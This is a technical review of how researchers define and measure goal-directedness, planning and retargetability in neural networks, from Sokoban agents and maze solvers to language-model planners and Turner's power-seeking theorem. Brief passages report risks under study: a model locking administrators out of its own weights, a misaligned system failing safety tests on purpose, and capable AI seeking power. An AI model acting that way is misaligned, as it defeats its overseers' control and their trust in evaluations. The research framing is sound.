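Filan later found counterexamples in the other direction, modelled on philosophers' stories about people who would have done the same thing whatever they chose. In the maze, a spare player could take over whenever the route lister is missing or broken. Removing the route lister would then make no difference to the prize, so the route lister would optimize nothing by the "better than without it" test, even though it still compares all eight exits. Flint's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't compare outcomes with and without the system.

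### Objectives recovered from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of behaviour, a reward function that the behaviour would score well on. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective that a perfect version of this method would recover. They contrast it with the objective that a searching system uses internally to score its options.

The table and the route lister share a behavioural objective, but only the route lister has an internal one. For the half-total rule, the behavioural objective an observer infers depends on which rewards the observer considers. If the reward can depend only on the prize at the chosen exit, the best fit is a player that wants large prizes and makes mistakes. If it can depend on all eight prizes, the observer can find a reward that the rule maximizes perfectly, just as Hubinger and colleagues could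 for a brick. So a theory of behavioural objectives needs a way to tell whether a goal explains behaviour or only redescribes it.

Yudkowsky suggests that a goal is worth mentioning if stating it, along with how capable the system is, shortens the full description of what the system does. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" is no shorter than "it always lands heads".

### Agents and devices

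Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar idea into a probability. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that it pursues. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_d is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible devices, and M_g is the same average over many possible goals:

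M_d = Σ w_d · P(actions | device *d*),  M_g = Σ w_u · P(actions | goal *u*).

The weights *w* can favour shorter descriptions. Agents don't have to be perfect, because for each goal the model includes players that take a wrong action some fraction of the time.

The experiments used a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move, which still leaves about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the path under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better fit.

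| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |
| Toward one balloon, then another (one fixed goal) | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
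| The same path (goals may change) | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

A gap of 6.85, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1. The last two rows matter most because they have the same path and differ only in the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on those assumptions, and present their probability as subjective.

They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without the program's external search. They call the network entirely reactive but say that it strongly invites description as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights. Leela's policy network would invite the same description for the same reason, regardless of how it computes its moves.

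Shortness is a limited guide, though, because a device can be any program, including one that takes a goal and works out the actions that serve it. Describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more than the length of that program to the length of the goal. In the maze, the shortest device that behaves like the table is something like the knockout program, which is only a few lines long. Orseau and colleagues mention weakening this effect with weights that also penalize long computations.

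### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour compared with random guessing. They call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, they model players of every level of skill. In a single choice, a player with skill β takes option *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to exp(β · U(*d*, *s*)), where U(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of that option. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. The score is

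MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ],

where π_β is the modelled player, *n* is the number of options, the sum runs over the system's choices and E averages over its actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting player also does so 80 per cent of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, the maximum for one choice between two options. A perfect player in the maze makes three such choices. If every layout has a single largest prize, it scores three bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. The two measures differ for a player that always finds the single smallest prize. It gets 0 bits from Yudkowsky's formula but the full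 three from MEG, because β can be negative and the behaviour is just as predictable.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function leaves the MEG score unchanged, and that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. They tested MEG on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal along a cliff edge in a wind. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. But the score stayed high when they inferred the utility function from the agent's behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explained this better than the one it had been given.

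Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so moving at random is as good as any other strategy for getting cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These are weak objections to MEG, the measure used by MacDermott and colleagues, because MEG is zero if no choice affects the utility, and they read a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as proof that there is none. A harder problem is how specifically to define the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and its path through one maze is consistent with all three.

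Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system is able to do and then how fully it uses those abilities for a given task. This helps distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't fully use it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a newer scheme, by Chiappetta and Mahari, that grades how well an AI system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect it. The scheme is close to Flint's perturbation test, but its lowest grade is for systems with "no goal representation", and behavior alone can't establish that a system lacks one.

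### Outcomes, risk and untried conditions

Flint thinks optimizing systems deserve special attention because they can reshape the world. A system that keeps reaching its target despite disturbances may also reach it despite people trying to stop it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention the possibility of a language model blocking administrators' access to its own weights. The administrators would be locked out whether the model searched for a way to do it or followed a collection of heuristics, but a definition that requires search might miss the second case.

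Critics mainly question whether this definition helps predict what a system will do in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score describes behaviour only in the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if different first steps lead them into different surroundings. A false goal may also fit a system's behaviour because it happened to coincide with the real one, as red things did with doors in Hubinger and colleagues' example. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's conditions could expose such false goals, and that knowing the algorithm might make this easier.

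*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, when that serves those goals. It proposes combining behavioural tests with probes of the system's internal representations.

Testing with more varied disturbances would catch many of these failures, as defenders of the outcome view can point out, but testers can try only the conditions they think of.

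## Planning as a behavioural profile: extra thinking time and harder problems

Guez and colleagues also judge a network by its behaviour, but they decided beforehand which conditions should distinguish a planner from other good players. They note that many definitions of planning require a system to use a forward model to consider possible future situations before it acts. Those definitions describe planning by its mechanism (explicit look-ahead) rather than its effect (foresight).

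Guez and colleagues raise the case of a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Its moves show as much foresight as the planner's, even though it may not look ahead. They don't say directly whether a definition of planning should exclude such a network, but they choose not to define planning by an agent's inner workings, and they call their approach behaviourist. They expect three things of an agent that can plan.

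- It should cope with new situations from an enormous range of combinations. A network that only estimates values will struggle to be accurate about every possible chess position, but a planner can work out the position in front of it.
- It should learn from fairly little data, because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position.
- It should do better with more time to think, especially where mistakes are permanent.

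In the small maze, excluding the half-total rule depends mostly on the third requirement, a gain from extra time. The rule needs no training data and does as well on new layouts as on old ones, so the first two requirements hardly count against it. It gains nothing from extra time, but neither does the knockout program, which finishes after seven comparisons. A gain from extra time suggests that the computation was unfinished, so a planner that always finishes won't show one. Nor will a network that copies a planner in a single forward pass, so a strict reading of the profile excludes the imitator that Guez and colleagues asked about.

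### What the DRC achieved

After a billion moves of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new Sokoban levels. A ResNet, a deep network without recurrence or memory, solved 96 per cent. Networks built with a planner's structure did much worse. One that runs imagined sequences of moves solved 84 per cent, one shaped like a search tree solved 57 per cent, and one whose layers mirror the working-backward formula solved 56 per cent. The ResNet's score is a problem for the first requirement, because a network that cannot use extra time met it nearly as well as the DRC.

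To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 different levels. The DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for a smaller version with one layer and one step per move. The agents could replay the same levels many times, which makes this a weaker test of learning from little data. The researchers also tested agents trained on four-box levels on levels with up to seven boxes. At seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5 per cent for the DRC and 18.5 per cent for the smaller version. In an earlier test, the performance of the network with imagined moves had fallen by 34 per cent.

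For the third requirement, they made the agent stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level while the network kept computing. The network runs three recurrent steps per move, so ten idle moves add 30 steps. They tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the DRC solved about 5 per cent more of them with the extra time. A level counted as medium only if a small DRC, with its memory wiped at every move, had failed it ten times, so quick reactions were not enough to solve it.

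A plain LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory doesn't preserve the layout of the board, showed no such gain, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee one. But LSTMs were poor Sokoban players to begin with, which weakens the comparison. Even a larger one solved only 74 per cent of ordinary levels.

Guez and colleagues conclude that the DRC has learned an algorithm for approximate planning. On their hardest levels, their best DRC solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes of computing, while an external tree search guided by a small DRC took ten hours to solve 94 per cent.

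### What the idle steps change

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and repeated the experiment. With six idle steps, it solved 6.87 per cent of medium levels that it had previously failed, and failed 2.23 per cent that it had previously solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a member of the team, also says in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the 5 per cent figure is a net gain in levels solved, since some levels are lost. With the extra time, the agent earned a higher total reward in another 19 per cent of levels and a lower one in 5 per cent. Its success rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

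Much of the gain came from avoiding hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. In one of these levels, it pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked a second box while trying to get a third onto its target. When given six idle steps first, it started with the third box, which left room for the others.

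If the network were running something like A*, the levels where A* examines the most positions should also need the most idle steps. A* examines positions in order of the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves still needed. Taufeeque and colleagues counted the positions A* examined before finding a solution, using the distance from each box to its nearest target as the estimate. The number of idle steps the DRC needed did not track that count, apart from a weak correlation toward the upper end. The shortest solution did tend to be longer on levels that needed more idle steps.

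This is evidence against only one kind of search. The distance estimate ignores the way boxes block each other, so this A* may examine thousands of positions on a level that a search with a better estimate could solve easily. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the DRC may search with a different heuristic, and they say they have low confidence in their conclusion that it does not generate and compare whole plans.

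They also found a likely reason why a network that always had three steps per move in training can use more. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move costs it reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves of a level. Six idle steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent went on to follow its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained versions that could stand still at a lower cost than walking, and these agents replaced much of their circling with standing still. Training had apparently taught the agent to buy time. (A probe of its activations points the same way, since the plan that it reads improves faster during circles than at other times.)

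This complicates the third requirement, because an agent that already takes the time it needs has less to gain from being given more. On medium levels, the benefit of idle steps grew until about 200 million moves of training and then slowly declined, although the agent kept getting better at the game. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it had learned when to pause. So a small gain can mean either that a network can't use extra time or that it already manages its own time well, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

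### From small mazes to large ones

Extrapolation is a more demanding test, because the extra computation has to solve problems larger than any in training. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on easy problems, then ran them for more rounds on hard ones. Such "deep thinking" networks compute

output = *h*( *r*( … *r*( *r*( *p*(*x*) ) ) … ) ), with *m* uses of *r*,

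where *p* encodes the problem *x*, *r* is a block of layers that the network uses again and again, and *h* turns the result into an answer. Training fixes *m*, but an experimenter can raise it afterwards without changing any weights.

The training mazes measured 9 × 9 and the test mazes 13 × 13. The network had to mark every point on the shortest path, and a single mistake counted as failure. Networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 rounds and over 70 per cent when run for 25. Networks of the same depth that had different weights in each layer did worse.

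Such a gain may simply come from information travelling further across the maze. Each layer passes information only between nearby squares, so with few rounds the start of a large maze may have no influence on the network's output at the far end. More rounds extend the network's reach, which researchers call its receptive field. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this explanation on another task, in which the network reads a string of ones and zeros and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A network with 68 separate layers failed on longer strings, even though it has the same reach as the recurrent network after 16 rounds. The recurrent network solved over 90 per cent of the harder strings when it had enough rounds.

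When the early networks ran for too long, their answers got worse, sometimes until nothing was right. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original problem into the block again at every round, so that errors in the activations can't erase it. The second is to run the network for a random number of rounds during training, then train it to improve on whatever state it has reached. The network can't learn a method that works only in round five, because it has no reliable signal of which round it is in.

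With both recall and the new training, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97 per cent of 59 × 59 mazes. Without the new training they solved 83 per cent, and without recall they failed. On 201 × 201 mazes the improved networks solved 74 of 100, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. One 801 × 801 maze took 20,000 rounds, equivalent to about 100,000 layers. On somewhat harder chess puzzles, the two changes raised accuracy by only about 4 per cent. Their main benefit in chess was that accuracy no longer fell after about 70 rounds. The DRC also receives the board at every step, which may be why its performance drops so little when it runs for too long.

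HUGINN-0125, the language model that Cui and Ye studied, reuses a block of layers in the same way, though their test questions did not get larger. *DART* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of extrapolation to invalid solutions far outnumbering valid ones. A large maze has one correct picture of its path and a vast number of wrong ones, and a network can end up at any of the wrong ones. The method changes how the network is trained. It leaves the recurrent block as it is and doesn't teach the network when to stop.

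Networks can show all of this behaviour without planning. The odd-or-even task has no options to compare and no future actions, but networks trained on it do better with extra rounds and extrapolate to strings 16 times as long as those in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues watched one work out its answers in order, from the beginning of the string to the end. Extrapolation is good evidence that a network has learned a procedure it can repeat, but the procedure need not involve any choice.

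### Other explanations for a gain

Extra thinking steps may help simply because they give the hidden state time to settle. A recurrent network begins each problem with a blank memory, and its first few steps may only bring its activations into the range where it works well. An experimenter could test this by giving the network its extra steps on a different problem and then switching to the real one. If settling explains the whole gain, steps spent on the different problem should improve performance as much as steps spent on the real one.

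In a similar test, Bansal and colleagues ran their maze network for 50 rounds on one maze, then replaced the maze but kept the activations. The network with recall moved away from the old answer and solved the new maze. After it had solved a maze, they also set all its activations to zero, and it solved the maze again. These experiments show that the answer depends on the current problem and can be rebuilt from a blank state, but they don't measure how much of a gain is due to settling. The network behaves rather like Flint's square-root program, which also recovers when somebody overwrites its guess.

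The activations also don't have to settle into a fixed state. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tracked the activations of Bansal and colleagues' maze network over thousands of rounds. On some mazes, the activations alternated between two states, or between two loops of states, while the answer stayed correct.

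In Sokoban, the gain might also come from a single better move. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the benefit must come from the extra computation, but that computation might only prevent a bad first push. To test this, one could record the first push the agent makes after thinking and force the same push on an agent that has had no extra time. If the second agent solves just as many levels, the extra time wasn't needed for the rest of the solution. The network might still have been planning, since it may have chosen the first push for its later consequences.

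For mazes, the most convincing alternative to planning is a local rule that the network applies repeatedly. In dead-end filling, every open square with walls on three sides becomes a wall, except for the start and the finish. Each round applies this rule to the result of the previous one. A blind corridor ten squares long disappears in ten rounds, one square at a time from its closed end, and eventually only the path is left. Larger mazes have longer blind corridors and so need more rounds. Dead-end filling therefore takes longer on larger mazes, as planning would, without ever following a route or comparing two.

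To exclude this explanation, an experimenter needs mazes where the rule fails. A looped corridor has no closed end, so none of its squares ever has three walls, and dead-end filling never removes it. When Knutson and colleagues added loops to the test mazes, the network's accuracy dropped sharply, and running the network for more than 30 rounds made no difference. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time.

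Even this rule doesn't fully describe the network. In the original mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, although dead-end filling would have solved them. Retraining networks with even a small share of looped mazes greatly improved performance on loops but not extrapolation, and the researchers couldn't identify what these networks had learned.

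Garriga-Alonso also saw dead-end filling in a maze network of this type. He is willing to call it a planning algorithm, but one that works only for this problem, because the network has room to represent every possible player position at once. Sokoban has far too many box arrangements for that. Dead-end filling counts as search in the broad sense because it narrows the possibilities until a route remains, but it would not meet any definition that requires candidate plans.

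The evidence on larger Sokoban levels is mixed. The DRC's last layers accept only boards of the size used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a simple readout that works at any size. The altered network solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes it had trained on, including one that it solved only after 128 thinking steps. But it solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger in both height and width. On a simple course where boxes must go up and down a series of lanes, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 on, regardless of the number of thinking steps. A procedure that could repeat indefinitely shouldn't fail at that size, though the imperfect new readout may be partly responsible.

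### Networks that can't take the test

A ResNet has no memory from one move to the next, so if the board stays the same, each idle move just repeats the same forward pass and gives the same output. Its gain from extra thinking time is therefore exactly zero whatever happens inside that pass, and a zero gain doesn't show whether it plans. The same is true of Leela's policy network when it evaluates an unchanged position.

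This matters because such a network might do in successive layers what the DRC does in successive steps. Taufeeque and colleagues could decode the ResNet's future box moves from its activations almost as accurately as the DRC's, and accuracy rose through the ResNet's early and middle layers. An experimenter can examine the intermediate layers to test whether more computation helps such a network, but that test isn't purely behavioural. Training a deeper network doesn't solve the problem either, because it has different weights and may have learned a different method.

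Language models are a partial exception. Their forward passes also have a fixed depth, but they can write out intermediate steps and read them back, so experimenters can give them more computation by letting them write more.

### Checking what language-model agents do

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) judge language models' planning by their behaviour and ignore their explanations. They wrote 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. The model receives each task in ordinary English, while a hidden formal description fixes which actions are possible in every situation. A program uses this description to check every action. A plan is valid only if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one reaches the goal.

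In the offline version, the model submits a complete plan. In the online version, it acts step by step and may inspect the situation at any time, but one impossible action ends the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online needn't be harder, because an agent can request the full description, make the same plan as it would offline and carry it out within the allowed number of calls. Worse performance online therefore can't be attributed to the environment.

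The best offline combination, GPT-4o writing out its reasoning before answering, solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks. The best online agent, also built on GPT-4o, solved 40 per cent. Online agents rechecked the situation before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and most failures were impossible actions that rechecking could have prevented.

Extra computation had uneven effects. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5 to 77.5 per cent but used about three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). There were only 40 solvable tasks, and none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts is a program that has the model propose continuations of a plan, score them and keep the best. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and lowered the success rate of three of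 the four models. The program and model together search, in the sense that they generate and evaluate options, but GPT-4o planned worse with the program than without it. Under the profile of Guez and colleagues, the combined system would count as one that can't make good use of its thinking time.

Ten of the tasks had no solution, so the models also had to recognize when no plan exists, which is not part of the three-part profile. They did so in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those came from a single task in which a robot could never pick up a ball. They wrongly gave up in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. A program that had tried every possibility could report that no plan exists, but a system that produces plausible plans has no such signal, and neither does an incomplete search.

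The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, all old by 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning, which already do some of what these prompting methods were designed to add. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the same tasks and checks would work on those systems unchanged.

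## Retargetability: can the same machinery pursue a new goal?

A user can ask a language model to stack blocks and then to assign hospital beds, because the prompt specifies the goal. The DRC receives a Sokoban board and returns a move, and the board can't specify any task except putting boxes on targets. Under the retargetability test, if an engineer can change a system's goal without changing the rest of it, the system must contain some problem-solving machinery that is separate from the goal.

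### General-purpose search

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Wentworth wrote the post after finding that people meant very different things by "search". Many pictured a program that generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones, and concluded that trained networks would never do anything so wasteful.

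His own example is planning a trip to a grocery store. A person with a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then picks a store near where she will be. Then she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, so she moves the trip to the end of the day. She may never compare two complete plans, because each constraint removes a large share of the possibilities at once.

A procedure that handles any problem in a wide class has to take its goal as an input, as a route planner takes a destination, rather than have one built in. NicholasKees and janus point out that even a system trained for a single goal may need such an input, because it may break its problem into smaller ones. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may contain a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that finds both has to accept Sacramento as a destination. Wentworth thinks training will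 favour this arrangement because one reusable procedure is more compact than many specialised ones. Ivan Vendrov replied that this argument applies only to recurrent networks, and so not to ordinary transformers.

Searching a large problem also takes heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialized. Wentworth's answer is that a general procedure can make its own, for instance by relaxing constraints. It ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the result as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line from the start to the finish, and the search can first try squares from which that line is short. The estimate is never too high, because removing walls leaves every real path open. If P is the set of real paths and P⁺ is the larger set without walls, then

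shortest length in P⁺ ≤ shortest length in P.

A new destination needs only a new line. He expects many heuristics to depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal. These heuristics can be weak, though, like the relaxed estimate in the A* program that Taufeeque and colleagues compared with the DRC.

Wentworth's definition specifies a search's inputs and outputs, but not how the search gets from one to the other. He treats evaluating consequences as a way to check the result of a search, not as a step the search must include. Sourbut objected in a comment on the post that this seems to admit the standard formula for fitting a line to data. That formula returns the best line for any set of points without considering alternatives. Whether it counts depends on how broad a "fairly broad range" of problems has to be.

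### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's companion post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), proposes using this idea to make AI systems safe. Engineers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to aim for, such as the user's intention. They would then find the AI's search process and make that concept its goal. If this worked, engineers would no longer have to worry that the network had learned a different objective from the one it was trained on, because they would set the objective directly.

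The proposal assumes that the AI has a usable concept of the intended goal, and that training has produced a general-purpose search. Wentworth concedes that either assumption could fail. He also wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the right concepts may exist inside the AI but be very fuzzy.

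Much of the debate in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* concerns the second assumption. One critic expects that an AI might compare ten plans, or even a million, but that most of the work would be in determining which plans to consider. Changing the goal would then change only the final choice among plans suited to the old goal. Commenters also pointed out that a search that calls itself on smaller problems has many goals at once, so an engineer would have to change the outermost one and leave the rest free to vary.

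### Asking for the smallest prize

Suppose the owner of the small maze now wants the smallest prize, or the leftmost one if several tie. An engineer only has to reverse the sign in the knockout program and make the route lister take the lowest score. In the table, the engineer has to change 99,999,990 entries, one for every layout except the ten in which all eight prizes are equal.

The half-total rule keeps this from being a clean division between search and storage. One change makes the rule turn toward the smaller total, and it then does exactly as well at the new goal as it did at the old one, because replacing every prize *p* by 9 − *p* turns one task into the other. The changed rule still makes the same kind of mistake. On 0, 9, 9, 9, 6, 6, 6, 6, the totals are 27 and 24, so it turns right and misses the 0.

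The same substitution lets the table pursue a new goal. The engineer can leave its entries alone and put a small translator in front that turns each prize *p* on the map into 9 − *p*. The table then gives the route to the largest number on the altered map, which is the smallest prize on the real one. By replacing each prize with its rank, a translator can serve any of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of preference among the ten prize values. Storing a separate table for each order would take about 136 terabytes, compared with 40 megabytes for the one table. Perhaps the translator and the table together count as a search, since the translator scores the exits and the table picks the highest score, but the table itself has no more machinery than before.

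The result of the test clearly depends on what the experimenter is allowed to do, so she should settle a few things beforehand:

- which goals she will try, since a new position for the old target is a much smaller change than a new kind of target;
- whether the system met those goals in training;
- whether she will change the prompt, the activations or the weights, and how much work it takes to find the right change;
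- how well the system has to do afterwards.

For the last of these, she needs two comparisons, because the unchanged system may already reach the new goal by accident and even a purpose-built system may often fail. One possible score is

(retargeted − unchanged) ÷ (purpose-built − unchanged).

If the unchanged system reaches the new goal in 20 per cent of trials, the retargeted system in 50 per cent and a purpose-built system in 80 per cent, the score is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or one half.

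### Policies that take a goal as input

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an extra input. In situation *s* with goal *g*, it gives each action *a* the probability π(*a* | *s*, *g*). Developers train it on many goals. In the maze, they could give the trained network an order of preference along with the eight prizes. There are about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ combinations of order and layout, so a million training examples would cover almost none of them.

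Accepting new goals is not enough to show that a network is searching. If the network does well on new combinations, it accepts millions of goals, most of them absent from training, without any change to its weights. But it may still be an amortized policy that has learned a version of the half-total rule that adds up ranks instead of prizes.

Retargeting is harder to fake when the new goal is of a different kind. Suppose the owner wants the largest prize on any route without two right turns in a row. The route lister needs only a new scoring line, because it scores whole routes. The knockout program needs more than a change of sign, because it would have to keep separate results for players who arrive at a fork by a left turn and by a right turn. So two programs that both search in the broad sense can differ a good deal in how easily they can be retargeted.

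### Steering a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to retarget a trained network. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights, to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

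About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, for 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. To check that the network used them, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a run on another maze. The most likely action where the two routes parted changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They then set a single activation in one channel to a high value, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

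They measured this by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target,

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

which makes long and short paths comparable. Averaged over the open squares of 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These are not success rates. On a ten-step path, 0.647 per step means about a 1.3 per cent chance of walking straight to the target, and 0.695 means about 2.6 per cent, though the mouse might still get there after a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other ways to track it. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

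It isn't clear that the mouse ever had a new goal. Mini and colleagues also measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations and subtracted that difference, which often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. This suggests that the edits that redirected the mouse changed where the network registered cheese, and that the mouse was still heading for cheese, but in a place where there was none. An experimenter could do much the same by changing the input.

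The study shows that part of the network can be redirected, but it didn't test for search, and one result is mild evidence against it. The mazes had no loops, so only one direct path led to the cheese, and a good route planner would consider only that path's length in steps. But the mouse was also more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This is what one would expect from a heuristic triggered by nearby cheese, though the researchers are cautious about the effect.

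### Later attempts

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent* (2025) reports a similar attempt in Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights. Probes on its activations could predict what it would gather or make next, but probes on the raw observations did about as well. Editing the activations along the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

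Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough to match the retrained copy. He could usually insert the weights for two goals together, and the agent then pursued both.

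The post concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range reasoning that an engineer could redirect. That seems right. The small number of weights is less impressive than it sounds, because finding them took 50 million training steps for each goal. In the ordinary game, the agent also already earned rewards for most of these goals. According to the post, the method probably wouldn't work for arbitrary goals.

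A stricter test could borrow the set-up of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which agents learn to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in 8 × 8 mazes, with a new maze every time. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible objects, so an experimenter could train a goal-conditioned agent to reach 11 of them and then test it on the twelfth. But the twelfth object (say, a blue ring) would only combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape. A better test of whether the agent can use its route-finding for a new kind of goal would be to ask it to visit two objects in a given order after training it to reach only one.

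Giving a language model a new goal is far easier, but it is harder to identify what has been retargeted. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested whether models could find the shortest path to a treasure in pictures of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 96 per cent, GPT-5.4 91 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 per cent, but the models gave up when the path was too long to write out within their token limit. Much of the computation apparently happens in the text a model writes, and a model may also plan piece by piece. Success therefore doesn't show that the network contains one search with a replaceable goal. Finding the shortest path is also a very familiar task, so an experimenter could test a less familiar goal by keeping the same pictures and asking for the route with the fewest turns.

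### Turner's mathematical sense

Alexander Turner, who supervised the study of the maze-solving network, had already used "retargetable" in a different sense. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider how choices shift when someone rearranges a decision-maker's parameters, such as the values it gives to outcomes. Let *f*(A | θ) be the probability that it picks an outcome from the set A when its parameters are θ. It is retargetable from A to B if there is a single rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

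if *f*(A | θ) > *f*(B | θ), then *f*(A | φθ) < *f*(B | φθ).

In Turner and Tadepalli's example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die to a ghost, get a cherry or get an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. Death is worth the most in two of them, and a fruit is worth the most in the other four. Swapping the values of death and the cherry turns every case in which death was best into one in which a fruit is best. More generally, if *n* rearrangements each turn every case that favours A into one that favours B, and never produce the same parameters twice, at least *n* times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli use this to argue that capable AI systems would keep their options open, and so seek power, under most goals.

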